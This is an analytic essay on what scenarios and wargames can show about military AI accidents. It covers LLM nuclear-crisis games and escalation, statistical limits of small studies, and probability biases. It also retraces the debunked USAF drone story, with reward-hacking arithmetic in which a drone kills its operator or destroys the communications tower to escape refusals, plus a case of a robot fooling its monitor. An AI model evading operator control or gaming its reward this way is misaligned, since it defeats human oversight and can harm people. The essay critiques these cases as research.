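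In the Global Eye story, one possible safeguard is for the United States to tell China at once that the interceptors were a mistake. In Payne's games, the models could have sent such a message after an accident but never did. If American leaders relied on a model's advice, they might not send one either. But nobody knows whether the message would have helped, since a government that had deceived its opponent for ten turns might not be believed. Researchers could test this with a version of the game in which one side announces its accidents, and another in which the opponent can inspect the system's records.

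### What causes the escalation?

In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), a short summary for general readers, Payne explains why models' behaviour in such crises matters even though nobody is giving them control of nuclear weapons. Models are beginning to advise human strategists, and Payne expects armed forces to use them in combat decisions below the nuclear level.

Panda and Reddie reject games between models as evidence about people but accept them as a way to study the models. They think the escalation is unsurprising, given the models' training data. The classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and far less has been written on how to end a nuclear war or tolerate defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on adversaries believing them. Officials express more doubt in private, but those conversations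 aren't in the training data. Panda and Reddie suggest that strategists should write more about restraint, partly because future models will be trained on it.

Their explanation is plausible for a tendency that all the models share, but it accounts less well for the differences in their behavior. Developers probably train their models on many of the same strategic texts, yet GPT-5.2 was far more restrained than Claude in games without a deadline. GPT-5.2 also became aggressive when it had a deadline, although its training texts were the same in every game.

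League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that the escalation comes from the design of the games. They are analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. They put two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, into a crisis over a long-standing border dispute and let the models playing them set their own aims. The two sides carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the sides again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. The models used nuclear weapons against each other only in the third version, in which League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

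League and Dawson say openly that this cannot settle the matter. They describe the work both as "a few runs" of each version and as a "three-run study", and either would be too few. Their games also differed from Payne's in another way, since their players wrote moves in their own words while Payne's chose from a menu. They propose an experiment that would vary both features, using one scenario and a single version of one model that its developer cannot update halfway through. The existing results fit into its four conditions like this:

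| | Players set their own goals | The game gives players a goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Players write their own moves** | League and Dawson's first two versions: no war | League and Dawson's third version: nuclear use |
| **Players choose from a menu** | Not tried in either study | Payne's games: tactical nuclear use in 20 of 21 |

If goals are the main cause, nuclear use should be common in the right-hand column and rare in the left. If menus are the cause, it should be common in the bottom row. League and Dawson estimate that a few hundred runs would be enough. With 100 runs in each condition, a difference of 20 percentage points between two conditions would rarely arise by chance. A version with a different scoring rule would be a useful addition, because Payne's rule gives territory to the side that escalated further, which could have the same effect as an explicit goal.

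League and Dawson also propose two larger studies. One would look for the point at which a model stops reasoning about the game and starts reciting history. The researchers would begin with an accurate historical situation and change it step by step until the model departed from the record. In a set of Napoleonic games they ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of earlier events. In an accident scenario, a model that recognises the 1983 Soviet false alarm may likewise dismiss Global Eye's warning because the 1983 alarm turned out to be false. The other study would check whether findings about one model hold for others.

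*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game for nine models in which only the language of the prompt changes. Several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine would decide when the question was posed as a move in an academic game. Researchers who use such a game may therefore observe behaviour that an officer asking a direct question would never see. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) asks models to choose from fixed responses to a crisis, such as a Chinese conventional attack that destroys half of America's nuclear arsenal. This format makes models easy to compare, but it cannot show how a model would deal with an opponent's reply.

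### Why more runs do not remove bias

Running one model many times gives a precise estimate of what that model does, but it doesn't bring the estimate any closer to what a person would do. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale.

Suppose that human commanders would launch in 20 percent of crises of a certain kind, and that a model launches in 60 percent. Both figures are invented. If an analyst uses the model to estimate the human rate, the typical error after *n* runs is:

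typical error = √(bias² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Here *p* is the model's launch rate, 0.6, and the bias is the difference between the two rates, 0.4. The typical error is 40.3 percentage points after 100 runs and 40.0 after 10,000, because the extra runs remove nearly all the random error but do not reduce the bias.

Using several different models helps to reveal biases that they don't share, but not a bias they all learned from the same books. League and Dawson therefore want to compare models with outside benchmarks such as human play, historical crises, or the best strategy in a game simple enough to solve mathematically. None of these fully solves the problem for nuclear war, because two nuclear powers have never fought one.

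If an armed force plans to use the model itself as an adviser, the model's 60 percent launch rate is the right quantity to measure, and more runs do improve the estimate. The model might still behave differently with real prompts and real data.

### Using models to explore escalation

In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay argues that games played by language models should be used to explore how a crisis could develop, and that prediction is the wrong standard for them. Keay gives a model military doctrine, historical cases and findings from wargames, requires it to weigh escalation against restraint, and runs it hundreds of times. The scenarios include a war over Taiwan in 2030. Nuclear use tends to occur when one side is about to lose the conventional fighting in the region, well before its survival is in doubt. It usually stays limited, and clear victories are rare.

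Keay reports that tabletop exercises led to similar conclusions. This agreement is encouraging, but it would be stronger evidence if the model had not first been exposed to findings from wargames. Keay could remove that material and run the games again to see whether the results still agree.

In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, a commentary from the Heritage Foundation, an American conservative think tank, Peters (2026) calls for models that estimate how likely each Chinese response to an American strike would be, as one input for commanders. In an invented example, a model gives a 10 percent chance that China would destroy the American base on Guam with a nuclear weapon and a 2 percent chance that it would strike Hawaii with one. Peters argues that if models can predict such responses better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use them. But nobody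 has a way to find out whether they can, and a figure like 2 percent looks much more reliable than it is. A commander who saw it might accept a risk that the model had underestimated.

Keay's version is safer for accident research. An analyst could run the Global Eye scenario several hundred times and collect the different ways the Chinese side responds to the interceptors. The analyst would learn little about Chinese commanders from how often that side retaliates. But one run might contain a move that the scenario's author had missed, such as asking Russia what its radar had seen, and the organisers could then put that move to human players.

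### Models as adjudicators and scenario writers

Panda and Reddie are more enthusiastic about models that assist the organisers, which do not need to behave like human commanders. Before the game, a model can draft injects, prepare answers to players' likely questions, and check the scenario for contradictions. It might well have caught the wrong election year in Johnson's Taiwan story. During play, it can help adjudicators judge an unusual move. Afterwards, it can search hundreds of pages of notes for places where players' stated reasons did not fit their decisions.

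The US Army War College has used a language model to help run Pacific Strategy, a three-day teaching game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Thomas Spahr and two colleagues described the game in September 2025 in War Room, the college's online journal. After each turn, instructors uploaded the scenario book and both teams' written plans. The model looked for points where the plans conflicted and recommended an outcome. When large battles broke out, the instructors decided who won and the model estimated the losses. It also wrote the intelligence reports that began the next turn.

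Spahr and colleagues call the results "universally positive", since students could concentrate on planning instead of learning complicated rules. They also note that the model sometimes invented facts, so instructors had to check every report. The government's software kept freezing and losing information, and the instructors switched to commercial models, often on their personal subscriptions. That raised a security concern, because even unclassified plans could show an adversary how American officers think.

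An organiser studying accidents should pay particular attention to how the model reached its rulings. In this first trial, the instructors gave the model no criteria, and it came up with its own, including how well a plan combined different kinds of forces and involved allies. These happened to resemble what the college teaches, but in an analytic game, criteria that nobody chose could decide the result without the organisers noticing. The instructors also changed some outcomes to make students deal with specific problems, such as recovering a disabled ship, which the organisers of an analytic game could not do.

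For a Global Eye game, the organisers should write the criteria themselves, keep the same version of the model throughout, and use it to adjudicate each move several times. If Chinese radar identifies the interceptors correctly in three of five rulings, the result is too uncertain to leave to the model, and a human adjudicator should decide.

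## Judging what a scenario or a game establishes

After the Global Eye games, the analyst has a written scenario, notes from the players and perhaps several hundred runs with language models. This material can support one claim well and another not at all, so the analyst should write down the exact claim before weighing the evidence for it.

### Five claims and the evidence each needs

The most modest claim is that the accident could happen. A written scenario can support this claim by giving one believable route from fault to harm, if specialists have examined every link. A physical test strengthens the claim by demonstrating a link, for example if engineers show the classifier pictures of glare and it reports launches.

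A stronger claim is that a particular safeguard would not stop the accident. One case can be enough here too, if the analyst claims only that the safeguard can fail. If a competent officer in a fair game approves the false launch, that disproves a manufacturer's promise that officers would always catch the fault. It doesn't show whether one officer in two or one in a thousand would do the same. A written scenario shows less, because its author decided that the officer would approve.

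The analyst needs many plays with the same briefing, and with players who resemble real crews, to claim that people *tend* to approve false launches. Claiming that the accident is likely also requires weather records, test data and operating logs, because players can't supply facts such as how often this kind of glare reaches the sensor or how often commanders leave automatic firing switched on.

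The hardest claim to support is that a policy would prevent the accident. The analyst has to compare games with and without the policy, give reasons to think that real crews would respond as the players did, and check that the policy doesn't create another way for the same harm to happen.

| Claim | Written scenario | One game | Repeated experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| This could happen | Yes, if every link survives expert review | Yes, and real people made the human decisions | Yes, though one play might have been enough |
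| This safeguard would not always stop it | Only by describing a way it could fail | Yes, if the safeguard fails without a push from the organisers | Yes, with a failure rate for the game |
| People tend to act this way | No | No, though the debrief may suggest why they would | Yes, for people like the players in situations like the game |
| This is likely | No | No | No, but it can supply one probability in the chain of events |
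| This policy would prevent it | No | No | In part: it can show fewer accidents in the game if only the policy differs |

How far down the table a study has to go depends on what its sponsor plans to do. Restarting a Patriot battery took 60 to 90 seconds, so the possibility of a clock error was reason enough to order regular restarts. Cancelling a missile defence programme because of the glare story would require much more evidence, since the programme might also save lives.

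### What a few games can rule out

Suppose three crews play the Global Eye game and all three refuse the false launch. That would be too little evidence for the sponsor to announce that human approval works. If each crew has a probability *p* of approving the launch, the probability that all three refuse is (1 − *p*)³, which is about 0.05 when *p* is 0.63. A safeguard that failed in 63 percent of plays would therefore still produce three games without an accident about one time in 20. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the three games cannot rule out any accident rate up to 63 percent.

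For *n* games without an accident, the formula is:

highest rate not ruled out = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Games played, none with an accident | Highest accident rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

If more than about 30 games are played without an accident, three divided by the number of games is close to the highest accident rate consistent with the results at 95 percent confidence. Lamparth and colleagues recruited 48 teams of experts, a very large number for this field, but 48 games without an accident would still be consistent with a rate of 6 percent. A safeguard against nuclear war has to fail far less often than that, and people cannot play enough games to show that it does.

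Small studies are much better at finding weak safeguards than at certifying strong ones. If crews approved only one false launch in 1,000, the chance of seeing even one approval in three games would be about 0.3 percent. An analyst who sees one therefore has good reason to doubt the figure of 1 in 1,000.

Comparing two versions of a game takes more plays than organisers often expect. If three groups play with the approval rule and three without it, the strongest possible result in the rule's favour is an accident in every game without the rule and in none with it. But even if the rule had no effect, three accidents among the six games would all fall in the same version by chance one time in ten. With four groups in each version, a perfect split would occur by chance only about one time in 35. Real effects are rarely this clear, and the analyst would need about 20 groups for each version to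 have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the accident rate from 90 to 50 percent.

Payne counted tactical nuclear use in 20 of his 21 simulated nuclear crises between language models. If the games were independent, the Wilson interval, a standard method, would put the underlying rate at roughly 77 to 99 percent. But the same three models played all the games, and each took part in 13, so one model's habits could shape most of the results.

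A rough correction is to count each of the six match-ups once: three between different models and three in which a model played itself. Nuclear use occurred in every game of five match-ups and in no game of the sixth, GPT-5.2 against itself. Five out of six gives a range of about 44 to 97 percent, and even that is too narrow because the match-ups also share models. For conclusions about language models in general, the sample is only three. Even if Payne had drawn those three at random from all existing models, up to 63 percent of models might never use nuclear weapons in his game.

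All these percentages are proportions of games. To convert one into a real-world rate, an analyst has to know how often the situation that starts the game occurs. Suppose crews approve half of the false launches they see in play. If the real Global Eye raises one false alarm in ten years, that means one mistaken launch in 20 years. If it raises one a month, the same game result means six mistaken launches a year, which is 120 times the rate.

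### How players differ from commanders

The arithmetic accounts only for chance, and human games also have distortions that more plays do not remove. League and Dawson point out that games give players a strong bias towards action that "runs contrary to reality". In a real crisis, waiting is often the most attractive choice, but experts who have given up a day to attend a game expect something to happen, and a team that decides to wait has little to do until the next turn.

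A control game can measure how much a false launch adds to the risk of war. Suppose the team in the Chinese command post attacks in three games out of ten when its radar shows nothing. If it attacks in four out of ten when the radar shows interceptors, the false launch has added little. An analyst who had run only the second version would have reported that false launches lead to war 40 percent of the time. League and Dawson complain that most of the self-described analytic wargames they reviewed lacked sufficient controls of this kind and did not adequately assess statistical significance.

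Players' backgrounds also influence their decisions, in ways League and Dawson consider hard to assess. A retired submariner may treat silence as normal, while a former diplomat may take it as a threat. Players also vary from day to day, and a crew that plays after lunch may be slower than one that plays at nine. Randomly assigning players to versions of the game spreads these differences across the versions, but with six groups, most of the diplomats may still end up playing the same one.

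Ordering a retaliatory strike in a game has no real military consequences, which may make players bolder. But their colleagues are watching, and some people are more careful in front of colleagues than alone. It is hard to know in advance which influence is stronger. Players also know that somebody designed the game to test them, so they will be more suspicious of the first alarm than a duty officer on a two-hundredth quiet shift, who does not expect a trick. A Global Eye game could therefore exaggerate how readily commanders retaliate and understate how readily officers trust the machine.

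These distortions affect a comparison between versions of a game less than they affect a single rate. If players are somewhat bolder because nothing real is at stake, they are bolder both with and without the approval rule, so some of the error cancels. This works poorly at the extremes, because when nearly every team attacks whatever happens, the comparison can't show a safeguard's effect.

League and Dawson also conclude from the faults of human players that analysts should judge language models against human play, not perfection. That is a reasonable standard for choosing players, but it doesn't make a finding about commanders valid, because human players and language models are both imperfect substitutes for commanders and may be wrong in different ways.

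### How detail makes a story seem likelier

Reading a scenario or taking part in a game may make people judge the odds less accurately. The best-known evidence comes from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), in which the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman studied the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. The pair can't be more probable, because whenever both events happen, that one happens too.

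In July 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and the other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean, which limits the influence of extreme answers) was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together. The second estimate was more than three times as high, even though two events together cannot be more likely than one of them alone.

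A causal link seems to make such stories persuasive. On average, 245 students put the probability of a flood in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people at 2.2 percent, and that of a Californian earthquake causing such a flood at 3.1 percent. In another test, 58 percent of students thought it more probable that a man had suffered a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had suffered a heart attack. When Tversky and Kahneman removed the link by asking about one man's heart attack and another man's age, the error rate fell to 29 percent.

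A good accident scenario gives a reason for every step. Even if each reason is right, the reader may overestimate the probability of the whole sequence. Tversky and Kahneman describe a second distortion, in which people judge an outcome that follows from a series of likely-looking steps to be more likely than an equally probable one that could come about in many separate, unlikely ways. Most machines can fail in many such ways, so this distortion leads people to underestimate the probability of duller accidents.

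Defenders of scenarios have a good answer to the Istanbul result. No forecaster saw both versions, so nobody gave contradictory answers. Those who read only about the suspension may not have thought of an invasion, in which case their estimate of 0.14 percent was too low and a scenario would have corrected it. We cannot tell from the data which group was closer to the truth. But organisers can ask people to estimate the probability of the outcome before and after they read the story, and ask each time how much of that probability comes from ways the outcome could happen that the story leaves out.

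*Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, by Collins, recounts another objection. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many such errors, including the conjunction fallacy, disappear when researchers ask about frequencies instead of the probability of a single event. Tversky and Kahneman also found that some changes to a problem reduced the error. For a Global Eye review, this suggests asking, "Out of 1,000 false alarms, how many would an officer approve?" and then, "In how many of those would the Chinese also strike back?" Reviewers who answer in that order will find it hard to make the second number larger than the first.

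Tversky and Kahneman accept scenarios as a way to stimulate the imagination, establish that an outcome is feasible and set bounds on estimates, but they object to using them as the main tool for judging probability. This distinction separates the first and fourth of the five claims in the table.

### Tetlock's scenario exercises

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades scoring political experts' forecasts, tested whether scenario exercises, which consultants sell as a cure for overconfidence, would improve the experts' judgement. Bryan Caplan's summary of the results on Econlib (2006) describes two exercises, one about the break-up of Canada and one about the Japanese economy. Before the exercises, the experts' probabilities for the alternative outcomes added up to about 100 percent, as they should. After imagining in detail how each outcome might come about, the experts considering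 Canada gave probabilities that added up to 158 percent on average. Each outcome had come to seem more likely, and the experts had not lowered their probabilities for the others to compensate.

The exercises also raised the probabilities of events that never happened. In a review of Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte calls the evidence of lower accuracy limited. Canada's survival is, after all, only one outcome. LeCompte adds that the inflation of probabilities was greater for experts than for educated outsiders, for scenarios of change than for scenarios in which things stayed the same, and for more detailed scenarios.

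Tetlock divides experts into "hedgehogs", who explain the world by one big theory, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and criticise their own. Foxes usually make better forecasts, but the scenario exercises inflated their estimates more, because their openness led them to take every story seriously while hedgehogs dismissed the odd ones. An organiser who invites thoughtful specialists to a workshop on AI accidents is therefore inviting the group most likely to leave with inflated estimates.

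Inconsistent probability estimates can be partly corrected. If an expert's probabilities add up to 158 percent, dividing each by 1.58 brings the total to 100 percent, so a 30 percent chance becomes 19 percent. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* tests a more careful version of this correction on intelligence analysts. The analysts were also susceptible to "unpacking", in which people change their estimate of an event when somebody lists the ways it could happen. Training in a structured method for comparing hypotheses did not make them more accurate. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to be consistent and then combining the analysts' answers reduced the average error by 61 percent.

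Training may also help. In a later forecasting project, volunteers received less than an hour of training a year, either in reasoning about probabilities or in developing scenarios. The scenario training taught them to question their assumptions, consider best and worst cases, and make the probabilities of all the options add up to 100 percent. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, calls this training a rare exception to the poor record of attempts to train people out of their biases. Tetlock's experts imagined futures without such discipline. An organiser can impose it by asking participants to put all their probabilities on one page, with a line for "none of these", and by returning any page where the total is not 100 percent.

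### Which futures people imagine

A group whose probabilities are consistent can still focus on the wrong scenarios. Kanwisher (1989), in *Cognitive Heuristics and American Security Policy*, traced several mistakes in American security debates to mental shortcuts, which led people to keep making the same arguments long after critics had exposed their weaknesses. According to Montgomery and Nelson, she used RAND's 1960 scenarios, 90 percent of which assumed a surprise attack, as an example of extreme scenarios crowding out likelier ones.

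The share of scenarios on a subject measures how much attention it received, so the figure does not show that RAND's analysts thought nine in ten nuclear wars would begin that way. There can be good reasons to give an unlikely event a lot of attention. According to Scouras, a nuclear analyst, the United States judged whether its missiles, submarines and bombers were adequate by considering what officials saw as the "most stressing scenario", a massive surprise attack. Engineers similarly design a bridge for the heaviest load rather than an ordinary one.

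This is a sound defence of the scenario as a test of whether American forces could survive and strike back, but a weaker defence of 90 percent, because an accidental launch is hardest to prevent when a false alarm comes in a tense week. The same mistake is possible with military AI. If nearly all the scenarios concern a sudden Chinese attack that only a machine can answer in time, planners will buy faster machines, and few scenarios will show what a fast machine does when nobody is attacking. An analyst can check for this by counting how many scenarios in a programme begin the same way.

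The sociologist Lee Clarke argues for possibilistic reasoning, which asks what conditions would bring an event about, and Montgomery and Nelson take up his argument. When nobody can estimate an event's probability, an analyst who insists on one will fall back on habit or a guess. People also tend to round very small probabilities down to zero and then stop thinking about the event. Possibilistic reasoning avoids both mistakes.

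Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise that imagined a smallpox attack on the United States, shows what a game can achieve. By Montgomery and Nelson's account, it revealed that policymakers did not understand biological attacks well and had few ways to respond. It also showed that hospitals had no capacity for a surge of patients, that state and federal authorities clashed over policy, and that the response needed civilians to take part.

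Most of these findings hold whether or not anyone ever releases smallpox. An official can check the shortage of hospital beds by counting them, and the shortage would also matter in an influenza epidemic. A death toll from such an exercise would deserve less trust, because it depends on how fast the organisers let the disease spread. The same distinction applies to a game about AI. If nobody in the room knew who could switch the system off, the sponsor can confirm that gap in the organisation, whereas a figure of two million war deaths is a product of the game's rules.

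Clarke's supporters can also point to the official commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which blamed them in part on a "failure of imagination". But Montgomery and Nelson cite Clarke's account that the FBI and the aviation authorities had received warnings about aircraft as weapons and did not act on them because they thought such a plot highly unlikely. On that account, people had already imagined this kind of attack, and another written scenario might have changed nothing unless it came with a precaution modest enough for an official to order without first believing in the plot.

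Possibilistic reasoning has also caused harm. After 2001, some American leaders followed a "one percent doctrine", under which they treated a threat with a 1 percent chance of being real as if it were certain. Montgomery and Nelson call the resulting vigilance over Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction a tragic example of this thinking taken to its limit. The doctrine is not even cautious, because it ignores the dangers of the response, and a war fought to remove a 1 percent threat usually has a greater chance than that of ending in disaster.

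An analyst can keep the benefit of Clarke's method by asking whether a precaution would still be worth taking if the scenario never came true. A second sensor for Global Eye would help against glare, software faults and deception, so a sponsor can justify it without knowing the probability of any of them. Striking Chinese radar before it can misread the interceptors would be catastrophic if the accident was not about to happen.

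### Checking findings against later events

Few studies have systematically compared old scenarios and games with what happened afterwards, though this would be the obvious way to judge how much they are worth. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) explains why judgements about national security in general are hard to score. If generals give themselves a 70 percent chance of winning each battle in a series, a researcher can count whether they win about 70 percent of them. But important national security events are too rare for such counts, officials seldom state a probability, and the most important judgements are often secret.

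Wargame findings are also hard to test because most of them are conditional. A game about a war over Taiwan makes no prediction for a year without a war. If the game leads both governments to be careful, it may help prevent the war that would have tested it.

Friedman scored officials on questions that already had answers, and they did poorly. In the study, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, statements that participants rated 90 percent likely to be true were true just 58 percent of the time. The study estimates that 96 percent of participants would have done better if they had been less certain in every judgement. This should lower trust in a panel of officials, whether they declare an AI accident "almost certain" or almost impossible.

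Predictions can be checked over longer periods if someone has kept the records. *Long range subjective probability* revisits questions Tetlock asked experts in 1988 and 1997 about whether countries' borders would change and which countries would have nuclear weapons. Researchers could not settle all of the questions until 2022. They could score the answers because the experts had given probabilities for clear outcomes by a fixed date. Few scenario writers do this, although people have graded AI 2027, a story about the arrival of very advanced AI, on its dated predictions.

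Waiting for a rare accident teaches little, even with good records. Suppose one analyst gives the missile accident a 1 percent chance each year and another gives it 0.1 percent. Ten years without an accident would have a probability of about 90 percent on the first estimate and about 99 percent on the second, so they would hardly favour either one. They would be strong evidence against an estimate of 50 percent a year, which gives ten such years a chance of about 1 in 1,000.

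Checking the links separately is quicker. The Pentagon could compare the share of false alarms that players approved with the share that crews approve in unannounced drills. If players reject nearly all of them and crews on night duty approve a third, the game does not reproduce some effect of night duty. Organisers can also play a past crisis with the names and dates changed and see how often the players do what the real officers did. The 1983 alarm is a poor choice because too many players know it was false. A single historical decision also shows only one of the ways the crisis might have gone, so twenty obscure incidents would make a better test than one famous incident.

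An analyst can make a study easier to check later, with almost no extra work, by ending it with a few predictions that someone else could score. "AI will make crises more dangerous" is too vague to score. An officer with access to the logs could score "In its first winter of operation, Global Eye will report at least one launch that no other sensor confirms" because it specifies a time period and a source of evidence.

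## Reporting a fictional accident as fiction

Even a careful study can mislead people if they mistake its invented accident for a test result. The best-known example is a story about a drone that killed its operator. In June 2023, news outlets around the world reported the story as the outcome of a US Air Force simulation, but the officer who had told it soon said that nobody had run such a simulation.

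### From a conference talk to a correction

The Royal Aeronautical Society, a British professional body, held a summit on air and space combat in London on 23 and 24 May 2023. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke there. On 26 May the society published *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* (Robinson and Bridgewater, 2023), which said that Hamilton had described "one simulated test" of a drone sent to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites. In that account, the drone earned points for each site it destroyed, but a human operator had the final say and sometimes refused, so the drone killed the operator. When its trainers took away points for that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

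The article quoted Hamilton as saying, "We were training it in simulation". The passage came near the end, under a heading about whether Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, was already here. The next paragraph described a talk by another American officer, whose series "Stories from the Future" openly uses fiction to make decision-makers think about new technology. Readers could therefore tell that the second officer's stories were fiction, but they could not tell that Hamilton's was too.

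Few people outside the field noticed until 31 May, when people began posting screenshots of the passage, often without mentioning that the drone had supposedly been in a simulation, according to *How a false story about the Air Force's 'rogue' AI* from the American military news site Sandboxx. The next day The Guardian (2023) reported a "virtual test staged by the US military". According to DroneXL (2023), The Guardian had repeatedly asked the society and the Air Force for comment and received none. One headline quoted by the British broadcaster Channel 4 read "AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, 'Kills' Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test".

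An Air Force spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, told the news site Insider that the service had conducted no such simulation. On 2 June the society added a notice to its article, in which Hamilton said that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. He said the Air Force had never run it and would not need to in order to see that the outcome was plausible.

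Stefanek's first statement was a poor correction. Stefanek said that Hamilton's comments had been "taken out of context" and were "meant to be anecdotal", but Hamilton's words "we were training it in simulation" describe a test in any context, and an anecdote is usually about something that happened. Defense One repeated the confusing word in its headline, *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report 'Anecdotal'* (2023). Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, quotes a clearer version from Stefanek in *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023): "This was a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation."

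Outsiders cannot check every simulation the Air Force has run. In *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator*, the American defence news site The War Zone pointed out that press officers at headquarters might not know about an obscure test at Hamilton's base in Florida. But Hamilton was the only source for the claim, and he withdrew it. Full Fact had no details of who had devised the thought experiment.

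### Why a drone might attack its operator

The story is about reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn the most points. Suppose a drone finds ten missile sites and gets 10 points for each one it destroys, but the operator forbids four of the attacks. These numbers, and the 50-point penalty in the table, are invented.

| What the drone does | Score with no penalty | Score with a 50-point penalty for killing the operator |
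|---|---|---|
| Obeys every order | 60 | 60 |
| Kills the operator, then destroys all ten sites | 100 | 50 |
| Destroys the tower, then destroys all ten sites | 100 | 100 |

The penalty makes killing the operator the worst choice, but the drone still gains 40 points by cutting off the orders. If the trainers also penalised an attack on the tower, the drone could fly behind a hill to block the radio signal. Fear of Landing's *Be Nice to Your Drone* (2023), a post on an aviation safety blog, explains that the penalty leaves the drone's underlying objective unchanged. The trainers would have to think of every way to break the link and penalise each one by more points than the forbidden targets are worth.

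This arithmetic works only if the drone can fire without an order. If its weapons stay locked until the operator approves an attack, killing the operator brings its score to zero. Hamilton's drone was supposed to need approval, so The War Zone asked whether it could rewrite its own rules. The War Zone also asked why the designers deducted points for attacking friendly forces instead of making such attacks impossible. Steve Wright, an aerospace engineer, described another common safeguard in the BBC's *US Air Force denies AI drone attacked operator in test*. Aircraft designers add a second computer, programmed by older methods, that can shut off the first if it does something strange.

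The drone would also have had to learn that attacking the operator or the tower stopped the refusals. For that to happen, somebody would have had to program both into the simulator as things it could hit, and make the refusals stop when it hit them. Defence and AI experts told the BBC they were very sceptical of the story, and people on social media suggested that any such test was more likely to have been a planned scenario than a case of a machine learning for itself.

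A reader of Fear of Landing suggested giving the drone more points for obeying a refusal than for destroying a site. If each obeyed refusal earns 12 points, the drone in the invented example gets 108 points for obeying the operator, compared with 100 for destroying everything. But ten refusals would earn 120, so the drone would score highest by proposing targets that the operator was certain to reject, such as hospitals.

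### The evidence behind the idea

Researchers call this behaviour reward hacking, meaning that a system meets its objective as written but misses what its designers wanted. Arnold and Toner report that it has appeared in the laboratory "over and over again". In one case, a boat in a video game learned to set itself on fire to earn points. In another, a robot learned to trick its human monitor into thinking it was succeeding.

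*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a technical survey, cites a catalogue of dozens of real cases from robotics, simulation and reinforcement learning. It also gives Skalse and colleagues' formal definition, under which a reward function is hackable if optimising it can decrease the true reward. The invented drone fits this definition because its score rises from 60 to 100 while it destroys targets that the Air Force wanted to spare. The survey advises developers to record a system's performance on its real task separately from its training score. For the drone, a count of disobeyed orders would have revealed the problem while the score was still improving.

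The robot that fooled its monitor is the closest of these cases to Hamilton's story because it also got around a human check, but it did so in a laboratory and attacked nobody. Such cases are good evidence that learning systems exploit badly written scoring rules. We cannot infer from them how often an armed drone would turn on its operator, or whether it could do so with ordinary safeguards in place.

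Hamilton's story adds no evidence to these cases, because nobody ran the test he described. He was right that an outcome can be plausible without a test, but this one is plausible because of earlier laboratory work, which he could have described to the audience instead. His job made the mistake worse, since people believe the head of AI testing when he appears to be reporting a test.

### How the story outlived the correction

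The society announced its correction in a social media post that began "UPDATED: Highlights from the Future Combat Air and Space Capabilities Summit" (reproduced in Aviacionline, 2023). The post did not mention the drone, so people who read only the post would not have learned that the story was false. The same day, an Instagram video told the story as fact and claimed that the drone "had a mind of its own", according to the PolitiFact fact check *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation* (Tuquero, 2023).

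Sandboxx judged that the correction had mostly been ignored. It gave no figures, but there are plenty of examples. The headline of Defence Connect's *Skynet goes rogue* continues "AI drone attacks operator to achieve mission". A copy of the society's article on Readwise, a read-later service, still has the original passage without the notice. The War Zone changed its headline and added an update, but its first sentence still reports Hamilton's claim that a drone attacked its controllers in "a simulated test", and later paragraphs discuss "the test". Willison (2023), a programmer who had quoted the passage on his blog, handled it better by putting the correction directly below the quotation, where readers would see both.

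People who knew that the story was hypothetical also passed on mistakes. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI* (2023) reproduces a news report about the retraction, but its heading refers to generative AI, which produces text or images, while the drone in Hamilton's story chose targets and fired at them. A researcher who counted cases by their headings would record a failure that never happened and attribute it to the wrong technology.

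*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) opens with the drone story and explains that the Air Force called it a thought experiment. Two pages later, it gives "the uncontrollable USAF AI drone system" as an example of an event that directly causes harm. A reader who starts there will think the Air Force had a drone it could not control. Kilian argues that analysts should look beyond such events to the pressures behind them, and a real accident would have served that argument just as well.

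### How CSET's missile scenario reached the press

The defence press accurately relayed Arnold and Toner's missile scenario, although it is more alarming than the drone story because it ends with a Chinese strike. Their brief includes the label "fictional, but plausible" and a warning that the exact events may never occur. The brief's web page describes the scenarios as "hypothetical but realistic".

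In National Defense's *How AI Could Go Disastrously Wrong* (2021), the columnist Yasmin Tadjdeh called the story a "startling, but fictitious, scenario" in her second sentence. She also broke up the quotation with the words "the report imagined", so a reader who skipped the introduction would still see that the glare and the launches were invented. She added one detail to the story, that the enemy missiles might carry nuclear warheads. An anti-nuclear group in Salisbury kept the word "fictitious" when it reposted the start of the column two days later.

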